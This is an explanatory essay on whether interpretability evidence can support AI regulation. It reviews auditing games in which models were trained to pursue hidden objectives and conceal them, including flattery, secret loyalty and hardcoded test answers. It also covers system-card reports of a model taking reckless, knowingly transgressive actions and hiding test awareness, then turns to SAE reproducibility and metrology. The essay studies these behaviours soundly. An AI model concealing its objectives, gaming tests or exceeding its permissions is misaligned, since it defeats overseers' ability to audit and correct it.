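In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic used a blind auditing game to test whether inspectors could find a model's hidden objective if they had better access. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes the game. The researchers trained a version of Claude to please reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, even where users would want something else. They taught it about 52 invented biases of these programs, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes even where it didn't belong. Then they trained it to conceal this objective when questioned.

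Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and failed despite extensive efforts.

Seth and Sankarapu cite the game as evidence for interpretability, but the successful teams had both the model's weights and its training data. No team had only one of these, so the game cannot show how much the internal evidence contributed. One effective technique did not use activations. The investigators made the model write the user's next message, and because it had learned to hide its objective only when writing as the assistant, it sometimes revealed the objective there. SAEs also helped, by revealing latents related to the objective that were active even on innocuous questions.

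Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game many times. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents found it in 42%. Interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data were both key to finding the objective.

A larger comparison favours behavioural methods. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to Russia's interests. They trained the models not to confess and gave an AI investigator different tools. After each investigation, the investigator could make up to ten guesses about the planted behaviour.

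| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model generating varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

SAEs gave little benefit overall. They helped with a model that was covertly sceptical of AI regulation, raising the investigator's successes from one to eight out of 16 runs, but two of the black-box tools raised them to 15. On the models trained most robustly against confessing, internal tools lowered the average success rate by three to four percentage points.

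This weakens the claim that only internal evidence can reveal a hidden property, but it does not settle the matter, because a better investigator might get more out of the same internal evidence. The investigator was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and it often failed to use what its tools showed. In one case, the model's hidden behavior was faking solutions to programming problems by hardcoding the test answers. The SAE surfaced a latent for the input and output formats of such problems, but the investigator kept asking generic questions.

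Marks suggested to VentureBeat that a company could give its model to the best available auditors and take some assurance from their failure to find a hidden objective. The formula above gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose the initial probability of a hidden objective is 10% and auditors never report one that isn't there. If they find hidden objectives 42% of the time when they exist, a failed search lowers the probability to about 6%. If they find them 13% of the time, it falls only to 8.8%. These rates were measured on a planted objective, and nobody knows whether auditors would do as well with one that emerged by itself.

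Auditing works better in easier cases. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two benign ones. But the saboteurs were not trained in concealment, which makes the absence claim hard to establish.

### What developers have learned from internal evidence

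Developers' system cards show what internal evidence adds. Anthropic used SAE latents and other interpretability methods in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The mid-2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that Anthropic's analysis of its internals indicated it was aware at the time that the actions were transgressive.

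Whether a rule needs this finding depends on what the rule prohibits. The log is enough for a rule against deleting a user's files without permission. But if a rule treats knowing violations more severely than mistakes, someone has to supply evidence that the model knew, and the model's written reasoning may not contain it. The same card reports that Mythos 5 often recognises tests but does not always say so.

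Internal tools can also improve behavioural tests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes experiments that suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested and then observed it in honeypots, staged situations that tempt a model to misbehave. When Anthropic suppressed these representations in Claude Mythos Preview, the model behaved slightly worse. In Claude Opus 4.7, the same kind of intervention increased deception by more than it had in earlier models. These experiments come closer than the other examples to solving the problem of identical records, because they estimate how much of a model's good behaviour depends on detecting the test. The estimate is rough because changing activations can disturb a model in other ways, so the model may behave differently under the intervention than it does when it detects no test.

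These are one company's findings about its own models, and readers have questioned some of them. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview card, points out that the tool used to translate activations into text may produce false descriptions. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that some of that card's conclusions are stronger than its methods justify, partly because monitoring a model's written reasoning misses anything the model doesn't write down. That limitation is a reason to seek more internal evidence.

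### Whether behavioural tests and safety cases are enough

Some people think a regulator can do without evidence from inside the model. As Seth and Sankarapu summarise this view, good behavioural tests and a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use) together bound the risk well enough for a regulator to act, as in aviation and medical devices. Aviation regulators accept a low enough estimated failure rate, along with inspections and incident reports, without requiring proof that an aircraft has no hidden defects.

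Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers know fairly well how aircraft and medical devices fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions they meet. Frontier AI has no comparable limits. This is a good reason to distrust a bound measured in a laboratory, but it also applies to internal evidence. A developer who validates a deception probe on staged examples has to assume that real deception looks similar.

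Advocates of *AI control* instead propose restrictions and monitoring that limit harm even if the model has a hidden objective. For example, a rule could require an agent to get human approval before it accesses a payment system. Seth and Sankarapu answer that such measures limit the risk only while they work and establish nothing about the model. That is true, but a regulator concerned about unauthorised payments may not need to know the model's motives.

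### Whether interpretability can carry legal weight

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), Orgad, Barez and colleagues argue that alignment "cannot be fully established without interpretability" because it concerns what a model optimises for. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that looking inside models might let developers characterise all the dangerous knowledge they contain. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to think interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but he has changed his mind.

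In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, a post from May 2025, Nanda argues that interpretability has problems as deep as those of black-box tests. A deceptive model could fake its outputs, but superposition and the errors of current tools also rule out very confident conclusions from interpretability, even if the model doesn't try to disguise its thoughts. He calls the usual argument for interpretability an isolated demand for rigour because it considers only the first problem. Nanda expects neither approach to be highly reliable against a system much more intelligent than people, and he recommends combining them because they may fail in different cases. He also lists ways to strengthen black-box tests, such as editing a model's written reasoning so that it seems to have decided it is not being tested. He is less sure what would happen if large numbers of AI systems did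 the research.

Nanda also thinks it would be extremely hard to prove that a model has no deception circuits. He asks how researchers would know they had not missed one, and how much of the model they would have to understand first. One reader replied that a developer who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part. A second reader agreed in principle but objected that, as far as they knew, no explanation yet accounted for more than 20–50% of even the tiny parts of a model it addressed.

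The comments also include a good argument for internal evidence. Companies put far more effort into training their models to sound friendly and harmless than researchers put into their test models. Outputs may therefore be less trustworthy in commercial products than in experiments like AuditBench, and activations may be relatively more informative.

Nanda's team has accordingly moved away from trying to completely reverse-engineer models and towards methods it can test on concrete safety tasks, as *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarises the change as a warning that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". But one of Nanda's examples of success is Anthropic's suppression of test awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods. The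 pragmatic position is therefore compatible with a narrow internal measurement that researchers have tested for a particular purpose, but it doesn't support a rule that assumes a full list of what is in the model.

Seth and Sankarapu largely accept the objection about immaturity. In *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025), Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu presented interpretability as the foundation for audits, certification and insurance, though they warned that persuasive but unsound explanations could turn audits into "explanation theater". In their 2026 paper, Seth and Sankarapu instead say that interpretability cannot yet close the gap alone, and they propose a voluntary pilot rather than a legal mandate. If the pilot cannot produce reproducible evidence, they say, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support. So even this case for internal evidence does not support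 a binding requirement now. In March 2025, Marks similarly thought it a little too early to require audits for hidden objectives, but he wanted the industry to consider making them at least best practice within the year.

### Access without a prescribed method

A different proposal is to guarantee experts access to a model's internals and let them choose the method. Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, call for a US standard that would let outsiders study a model's internal computations without copying its weights. Their template is the National Deep Inference Fabric, a research service that runs outsiders' code on the same secure system as the AI model. They write more about American competitiveness than about regulation, but the same arrangement would work equally well for inspectors.

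Access rules do not go out of date when a better tool replaces the SAE, and they would have helped the fourth team in the auditing game. Seth and Sankarapu reply that voluntary access today is mostly behavioural, and that seeing the activations does not remove superposition. An access rule also does not settle whose analysis counts when a developer's experts and a regulator's experts disagree, and the EU's new powers of inspection already leave that question open. Bau and colleagues want NIST to set up a working group to codify best practices for interpretability research, so their proposal does not leave everything to individual experts.

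For now, an access rule is probably safer. It lets inspectors look for evidence of a problem without treating their failure to find any as proof that there is none.

### A procedure for the drafter

1. Write the claim in one sentence and name the harm it is meant to prevent. If the harm is something the model does, such as misleading customers about refunds, write a behavioural rule with stated test conditions and a maximum rate, and stop.
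2. If the claim concerns what the model can do, require tests that make a serious attempt to bring the ability out, including by training the model. Stop there too.
3. If it is an absence claim, try to restate it as a bound on behaviour or a restriction on use. "No deception feature" could become "does not systematically produce false beliefs in users under these conditions", which is close to the EU code of practice's definition of deception. If the new version prevents the harm, use it.
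4. If it does not, ask whether the model could recognise the tests and change its behaviour. A credit scorecard cannot, so behavioural tests will do. A frontier language model often can.
5. For a model that can, look for an internal method that has found planted examples of the property in similar models, with known rates of misses and false alarms, and that adds something to the best black-box tools. If there is none, write a behavioural rule, give inspectors access to the internals, and do not let anyone certify the absence.
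6. If there is such a method, internal evidence may belong in the rule. The drafter then has to find out whether a second laboratory, with its own dictionary and random seed, would report the same thing.

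## How much features change with dictionary size, random seed and data

Suppose an inspector trains an SAE on a model, finds a latent that is active when the model conceals something, and writes the latent's number in a report. A second inspector then trains another SAE on the same model and looks for a matching latent. Researchers have compared SAEs in this way many times, usually changing only the dictionary size, the random seed or the amount of training data.

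Most of them compare latents by *cosine similarity*. For two directions of length one, this is

$$\cos(\mathbf{d}_1, \mathbf{d}_2) = \mathbf{d}_1 \cdot \mathbf{d}_2,$$

which is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. The usual cut-off for treating two latents as the same is 0.7. That is fairly loose, since two such directions are still about 46 degrees apart. But it is far above chance: in the 768-dimensional activations of GPT-2 Small, even the closest of 16,384 random directions would usually score below 0.2.

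### Dictionary size

A larger dictionary might only split the latents of a smaller one, as happened with base64, or it might contain something new. To find out, Leask and colleagues moved latents between their eight GPT-2 SAEs, a method they call *SAE stitching*. They added one latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error again. If the error fell, the latent carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and they called it a *novel latent*. If the error rose, the latent duplicated information the smaller dictionary already covered, and they called it a *reconstruction latent*.

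Testing every combination would have taken too long, so the researchers classified a latent as novel if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. They chose this cut-off after looking at the data, and used 0.4 for SAEs on another model, Gemma 2 2B. A standard that fixed one number for all models would therefore have little support.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 (43%) had no close match among the 768 in the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE have a similarity of about 0.3. When this latent was active, error was higher than at other times by 0.59 in the smaller SAE and 0.29 in the larger one. The model was representing something about the phrase that the smaller SAE largely failed to capture.

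Novel latents continued to appear as the dictionaries grew. Leask and colleagues went from 768 to 12,288 latents in four stages, first adding the novel latents and then swapping the related groups. Both steps reduced the error on average.

A rule that simply demands a very large dictionary may not be enough, because some latents in the larger SAEs seemed to be combinations, like the "blue square" latent. Each of these was close to several latents in a smaller SAE. To test this, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a *meta-SAE*, on the directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction.

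The latent for Albert Einstein split into latents for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system split into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. In a test on 1,000 latents, GPT-4o-mini used descriptions of the parts to pick the original latent out of five options and was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

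The breakdown is only partial, however, because the meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions. "German, scientist, famous" would fit Max Planck as well as Einstein, and whatever separates the two may lie in the remaining 45%. The experiment is good evidence that many latents in large dictionaries are not atomic. It does not show that their parts are atomic, and Leask and colleagues do not claim that they are.

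### Random seed

An analyst can give reasons for choosing a dictionary size, but the random seed, which sets an SAE's starting weights, is arbitrary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the sixth layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model, changing only the seed. Both had about 32,000 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

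Latents have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing between the two SAEs' latents with the highest average similarity. They did this separately for the encoder weights and the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both similarities were at least 0.7. By this test, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. On Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, two SAEs with 131,000 latents shared only 30%.

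Training more SAEs slowly reduces the share of latents without a match. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE still had no match in any of the other eight, and the curve that best fits the results levels off above zero. Many of the unmatched latents have a clear meaning. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the latent it was paired with in a second SAE responds to characters inside longer words. An inspector using the second SAE would have no latent for those citations, even though nothing was wrong with the training.

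Overlap fell as Paulo and Belrose added latents or let more of them be active at once, and it rose with longer training. SAEs trained with the simple sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, which helps explain why agreement looked higher in earlier results. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, 2024) found that ordinary SAEs on GPT-2 Small were similar across two seeds, but SAEs trained only to preserve the model's output were quite different, apparently because many sets of latents can produce the same output.

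Agreement between published dictionaries can also be misleading. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it trained every SAE in Gemma Scope, its widely used public collection, from the same seed. Inspectors who compared dictionaries from that collection would probably overestimate how well dictionaries trained from different seeds agree.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), the most optimistic researchers here, want the field to treat consistency as a standard test of an SAE. In *Position*, they reached a score of 0.80 with TopK SAEs on a language model's activations. The score is the average similarity of matched latents, not the share that match. For example, a score of 0.80 could mean that 60% of latents matched perfectly and the other 40% had a similarity of 0.5.

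Song and colleagues also prove that two dictionaries must agree, apart from order and scale, under certain conditions. Each must reconstruct the data exactly with at most $k$ latents per input, no two such combinations of latents may give the same activation, and the data must be varied enough. The theorem guarantees enough variety with a suitable set of

$$n = k\binom{m}{k}^2$$

examples, where $m$ is the dictionary size. For the small artificial dataset on which they tested the idea, with $m = 16$ and $k = 3$, that is 940,800 examples. Their TopK SAEs scored 0.97 with 50,000, so the theorem asks for more than is needed. For 16,384 latents with 64 active at once, $n$ has more than 360 digits. The theorem explains why agreement is possible in principle, but no laboratory could use it to certify a real dictionary.

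### Stable and unstable latents

An overall figure such as 42% hides large differences between latents. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured them one by one. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, on identical data with different seeds. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7:

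$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other SAEs with a match for latent } i}{95}.$$

This *reappearance probability* averaged about 0.75, but few latents were near the average. About 52% were *stable* (a probability of 0.95 or more), and about 10% were *unstable* (0.05 or less). The average is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because Gerasimov and colleagues used a different model and a smaller dictionary and did not require the encoder weights to match.

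The stable latents also contributed much more to reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random groups of latents and measured how much worse both became. Because unstable latents are active less often, they switched off four times as many of them as stable ones, but this still did much less damage. Unstable latents tended to respond to spelling, such as words that begin with "Tro", while stable ones more often responded to phrases and meanings. GPT-5 correctly distinguished the two kinds 88% of the time from short descriptions alone.

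When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, which suggests that stable latents reflect something the model has learned. Automatically written descriptions of the random model's latents could still score well, so a convincing description is not evidence that a latent will reappear.

This is the most encouraging result in the literature for anyone who wants to write a rule about latents, but it has limits. Importance was averaged over ordinary web text, so a latent that is active only when a model deceives its overseers would have almost no measured importance, however much it mattered to a regulator. Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so a rare and dangerous property may well be more likely to fall among the unstable ones, though none of these experiments tested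 a deception latent.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* examined hundreds of SAEs and found that the latents contributing most to the total activation were harder to interpret and more often duplicated other latents.

The proportion of unstable latents also varies with the model and the layer. It was only 0.5% in a late layer of Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 latents, but 47% in a middle layer of Pythia-160M with 65,536 latents. More training reduced the proportion up to a point. In the main GPT-2 setting, it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

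Gerasimov and colleagues found that individual unstable latents rarely reappeared, but the *subspace* they spanned, meaning everything one can build by adding them together, was much the same from seed to seed. This suggests that unstable latents are not pure noise. Similarly, two surveyors can describe every position in a flat field using different pairs of compass directions, with no direction in common. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 reappeared almost every time, while the 20 reappeared about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs recovered similar planes.

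A rule that named the subspace of GPT-2's unstable latents, instead of one latent, would not pick out deception or any other single concept. That subspace has an effective size of roughly 450 to 500 dimensions out of 768, so it will respond to nearly any text.

### The chance of finding every named latent

Suppose that a rule lists ten latents that an inspector must locate before testing a model. If each reappears in a new SAE with probability $p$, independently of the others, the inspector finds all ten with probability $p^{10}$:

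| Reappearance probability of each latent | Chance of finding all ten |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.995 | 95% |

So an inspector using ten latents drawn at random from the GPT-2 dictionary would nearly always have gaps. Even with ten latents at the threshold for "stable", the inspector would have gaps two times in five.

Treating the latents as independent is a simplification. Latents that describe the same region of the activations may appear and disappear together, which raises the chance of finding all ten. One may also replace another, which lowers it. For weak latents, at 0.75, the true chance could be anything from 0% to 75%. For strong latents, at 0.95, it lies between 50% and 95%. Each is missing from 5% of SAEs, so even if no two were ever missing from the same SAE, all ten would be present in half of them.

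A drafter could choose only latents with a near-perfect record of reappearing, but establishing such a record takes many SAEs. If a latent reappears in all 95 other SAEs, we can be 95% confident only that its true probability of reappearing is above about 0.969, by the same formula that bounds a failure rate after a run of clean tests. For ten such latents, assuming independence, the lower bound on the probability that all ten reappear is about 73%. Raising the bound for a single latent to 0.995 would require almost 600 SAEs without one failure.

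All these figures assume that the second inspector changes only the seed. An inspector who also changes the dictionary size or the training text has no such probability to rely on.

### Training data

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how the amount of data affects the result. They trained SAEs on activations from 5 million, 25 million and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They kept the number of training steps the same and used Paulo and Belrose's strict definition of a shared latent. These are the results for two kinds of SAE on Gemma 2 2B:

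| Training tokens | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: shared | ReLU: same partner | ReLU: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that limits the total number of active latents across a batch of inputs, and ReLU is the simple version with a sparsity penalty. "Same partner" means only that the encoder and decoder pairings agree on a latent's counterpart. This is a weak test, since in one example both pairings matched a latent for medical topics such as cancer with a latent for mathematical expressions and code.

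The usual measures of SAE quality barely reflected these differences. Reconstruction and the ability to detect a known concept from a single latent were both already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, and closer still at 25 million. Other scores, including several that measure the effects of intervening on latents, went up and down without a clear trend. Two laboratories' SAEs could therefore both meet a minimum reconstruction score while having few latents in common, so a standard that set such a minimum would not make the laboratories' findings comparable.

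The figures in the table may even overstate how well features match across dictionaries. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the matched latents have the same number in both dictionaries. This is very unlikely to happen by chance among thousands of latents, so the SAEs probably started from the same random weights. Independent laboratories would not start from the same weights unless a standard specified the seed.

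The choice of text matters as well as the amount. When Ghosh and colleagues selected activations for variety instead of at random, the latents became easier to describe automatically but reconstruction got worse. A developer who wanted readable latents would therefore have good reason to train on different data from an inspector who wanted faithful ones.

### Attempts to make dictionaries agree

The simplest remedy is to use a more consistent kind of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several kinds on the same GPT-2 layer, each with 16,384 latents. *Explained variance* is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE's reconstruction captures.

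| Type of SAE | Average active latents | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 72% | 3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52% | 10% |

Here the most reproducible dictionary is also the least complete. A rule that rewarded only agreement between laboratories would encourage them to use that dictionary, and a claim that a model lacks a feature would then rest on a less complete description of the model.

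*Pooling* partly avoids this drawback. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance probabilities and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It had far fewer unstable latents than an ordinary dictionary and explained almost as much variance. It did slightly better on two benchmark tests and slightly worse on two others. However, the reappearance probabilities of some latents fell during the final training, apparently because less reproducible directions are useful for reconstruction. Pooling also deliberately discards rare latents, so it suits a regulator who wants a dependable list of common features better than one looking for a single rare feature.

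*Archetypal SAEs* restrict each latent to directions derived from the training data. The method was developed for image models, and when Gerasimov and colleagues tried it on a language model's activations, they could not get competitive reconstruction.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small penalty on the size of the SAE's weights. On Pythia-70M, the share of live latents that reappeared across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. The latents also became more useful for *steering*, which means adding a latent's direction to the activations while the model writes. Among latents for which an automatic method could produce a valid explanation, steering moved the text towards the expected concept in 13.0% of attempts, up from 6.3%.

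But the penalty killed about 90% of the latents. At one setting, only 1,699 of 16,384 remained. The number of reproducible latents roughly doubled, from about 330 (2% of 16,384) to about 600 (35% of 1,699), and the rest of the increase in the percentage came from the smaller total. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary size, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents might learn something similar, but they did not test this.

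### Decomposing the weights

Some researchers think activations are the wrong place to look for a model's units. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that methods based on activations have not produced a canonical way to factor a model, and that researchers should look in the weights for the mechanisms that training has written there. This approach is called *parameter decomposition*, and early versions were slow and sensitive to their settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced both problems, though only for very small models.

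Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, then applied a new version to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their method writes each table of weights as a sum of simple tables, called subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c \mathbf{u}_c \mathbf{v}_c^{\top}.$$

Each subcomponent responds to one input direction, $\mathbf{v}_c$, and writes one output direction, $\mathbf{u}_c$. For every input, a second network estimates which subcomponents the model needs. Training requires the model's output to stay nearly the same when any combination of the others is fully or partly switched off, including combinations chosen to change the output as much as possible.

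This requirement discourages splitting. Suppose the method replaced one mechanism with ten narrow copies and marked only one as needed on each input. Some tests would leave several of the other nine switched on, and their combined contributions would make the output wrong.

The analyst's choice of size, which causes so much trouble with SAEs, hardly mattered for subcomponents. When Bushnaq and colleagues made eight times as many subcomponents available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest version had more than one match in the largest, compared with 57.0% for *transcoders*, relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input, over the same eightfold increase.

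The subcomponents still varied with the random seed. Between two seeds, the average similarity of the closest matches was about 0.5 for the input and output directions taken separately, and 0.28 for whole subcomponents. Untrained subcomponents scored about 0.13 and 0.01 respectively, so training did produce some agreement, but transcoders trained in the usual way reached 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues are not sure that this is a defect, because they think it quite possible that a network has a range of equally good decompositions and no single correct one. If so, better tools will not end the disagreement between laboratories.

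The decomposition also failed under a harder test, in which the search for damaging combinations ran for 160 steps instead of 20. The gap between its predictions and the model's grew about thirtyfold. An inspector could not yet rely on a finding that a part is not needed in a given case, even for a model thousands of times smaller than a commercial one.

### Objects that a rule could name

The things inside a model that a rule could refer to differ in how well they carry over from one laboratory to another.

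| Object | What a second laboratory needs | What happens when it trains its own tool | Possible place in a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent number | The original SAE file | The number means nothing in a new dictionary | Only together with a published dictionary |
| Concept label, such as "deception" | A method for choosing the latents that fit | The label may fit several latents or none | The purpose of a test, not the thing measured |
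| Stable latent | Its direction and its record over many seeds | It usually reappears if only the seed changes | Evidence that something is present |
| Subspace | The set of directions that span it | It is similar across seeds but very broad | Research and screening |
| Probe direction | The labelled examples and the training recipe | It needs no dictionary but changes with the examples | A reading on stated prompts |
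| Circuit | The task, the method and the share of behaviour to explain | It depends on the analyst's choices | Supporting evidence |
| Effect of an intervention | The direction, its strength, the prompts and the scoring | It depends on the direction used | A check that a direction affects behaviour |

The latent number is the most precise entry in the table but the least portable, because "Latent 2,782" identifies one exact direction in only one file. Everyone understands the concept label, but the word alone doesn't show which latents it covers.

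Stable latents can reasonably support a finding that a concept is active in a model. If a latent that reappears in nearly every SAE is active while a model destroys its logs, a developer cannot easily dismiss it as an accident of one training run. But failing to find an active stable latent is poor evidence that the concept is absent, because the concept may not have a stable latent.

A probe direction avoids many of these difficulties. A common type of probe, a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, has a single best solution for a given set of examples, so two laboratories that use the same examples and procedure get the same direction whatever random seed they use. Two teams that write their own examples of deception will still get different probes, but examples, unlike random seeds, can be read and debated.

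An inspector can observe the effect of an intervention in the model's output by adding or removing a direction and counting how often the behaviour changes. Different laboratories could agree on this count even if they disagreed about what the direction represents. But they would first have to use the same direction, since in the steering experiments on Pythia-70M, changing how the SAE was trained could double the success rate.

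The practical way to ensure that two laboratories use the same latent, probe or intervention is to publish a file with its exact direction and the model version and layer it applies to. Every experiment described here kept the model fixed. Once a developer retrains the model, the direction in the old file may no longer correspond to anything in particular, and someone has to produce a new file using a procedure that the rule specified in advance.

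## Fixing the procedure when the quantity has no independent definition

Regulators already limit some quantities that are defined only by how people measure them. *VIM3*, JCGM's international vocabulary of metrology (the science of measurement), defines a *measurand* as the "quantity intended to be measured". The length of a table does not depend on the instrument, so a tape measure and a laser should give the same result. A *method-defined measurand* is instead defined by a documented and widely accepted procedure, and "only results obtained by the same procedure can be compared". CCQM (2019), the international committee for measurement in chemistry and biology, takes this definition from an ISO standard.

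One example is the blood test for creatine kinase, an enzyme that leaks out of damaged muscle. Laboratories do not count its molecules. They measure how fast it drives a chemical reaction, and the speed depends on the temperature and on what else is in the tube. In JCTLM's *Glossary* (2023), a reference work for laboratory medicine, the full name of the quantity therefore includes the procedure: it is the enzyme's activity as measured "in the IFCC reference procedure in human serum". (The IFCC is the international federation of clinical chemists.)

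The acidity scale, pH, is a closer parallel to deception because it has a clear definition but cannot be measured directly. Chemists define pH by the activity of hydrogen ions, but, as CCQM explains, no thermodynamically valid method can measure the activity of a single kind of ion. So chemists agreed to use a particular electrical cell and a conventional formula for the part they could not measure.

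CCQM accepts a method-defined quantity only if the method has international agreement and gives a reference point that is stable over time. The moisture content of grain does not qualify, because countries use different oven-drying procedures and get widely different results. Neither does the protein content of food by the Kjeldahl method, which measures nitrogen and multiplies it by a factor that depends on the food. CCQM recommends the narrower name "amount of nitrogen" for what the Kjeldahl method measures. A drafter could similarly regulate "the reading of this probe on these prompts" instead of "deception".

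### Fine particles in air

PM2.5 refers to airborne particles up to about 2.5 micrometres across, small enough to get deep into the lungs. The US monitoring rules, *Ambient Air Monitoring Reference and Equivalent Methods* (eCFR, 2026), define PM2.5 as particles of this size "as measured by a reference method" or an approved alternative. This definition is deliberately circular. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), it is difficult to define accuracy "in an absolute sense" because particles vary in size and some evaporate. The regulation instead defines accuracy as agreement with a reference sampler running at the same place and time.

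In the reference method, a pump draws air for 23 to 25 hours through an inlet and a separator that removes larger particles. The remaining particles collect on a filter, which technicians weigh before and after sampling. The concentration is

$$C = \frac{m_{\text{after}} - m_{\text{before}}}{V},$$

where $V$ is the volume of air, about 24 cubic metres. The annual limit is 9.0 micrograms per cubic metre, so a filter exposed to air exactly at the limit gains 216 micrograms, or about a fifth of a milligram.

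Because there is so little material to weigh, small details can affect the result. The regulation fixes the filter's material, diameter, pore size and thickness. Filter sellers must drop sample filters from each batch onto a hard surface from 25 centimetres to check that the filters don't shed material. Engineering drawings specify the shape of the inlet, and one of the two permitted separators needs one millilitre of a named oil of specified density and viscosity. Manufacturers can design most other parts as they like, as long as the sampler performs within stated limits.

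The regulation also covers samplers that stop early. The regulator may assume that the air contained no particles for the rest of the day, and if the result is still above the daily limit, it counts as a valid exceedance. An incomplete sample can therefore prove a breach but not compliance. A rule about internal readings could treat an incomplete run of test prompts the same way.

### How another instrument earns equivalent status

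A filter gives one number per day and somebody has to weigh it, so many air agencies prefer monitors that report every hour. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approves such monitors as "equivalent methods" and publishes them in EPA's *List of Designated Reference and Equivalent Methods* (2026). A manufacturer must first run the new monitor beside reference samplers and meet these criteria:

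| Criterion | Requirement for a continuous PM2.5 monitor |
|---|---|
| Places | Four, with different climates and particle chemistry |
| Test campaigns | Five, including both winter and summer at the Californian site |
| Comparisons | At least 23 days in each campaign |
| Instruments | Normally three reference samplers and three new monitors |
| Scatter among the new monitors | At most 15% |
| Slope | Between 0.90 and 1.10 |
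| Intercept | Within 2.0 micrograms per cubic metre of zero, and closer for some slopes |
| Correlation | At least 0.93 to 0.95, depending on how much the concentrations vary |

The slope $b$ and intercept $a$ come from fitting a straight line to the daily averages,

$$\text{new monitor} = a + b \times \text{reference}.$$

All these criteria are necessary because each can miss a fault that another detects. A monitor that always read 50% too high would have a correlation of 1 but would fail on its slope of 1.5.

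The permitted error is large compared with the limit. With a slope of exactly 1, the rules allow an intercept from −2.0 to about +1.85, so an approved monitor could read from 7.0 to about 10.85 where the reference method reads 9.0. The intercept is a constant error, so averaging over a year does not remove it. Two towns with the same air could get opposite findings on whether they meet the limit if they used different approved monitors.

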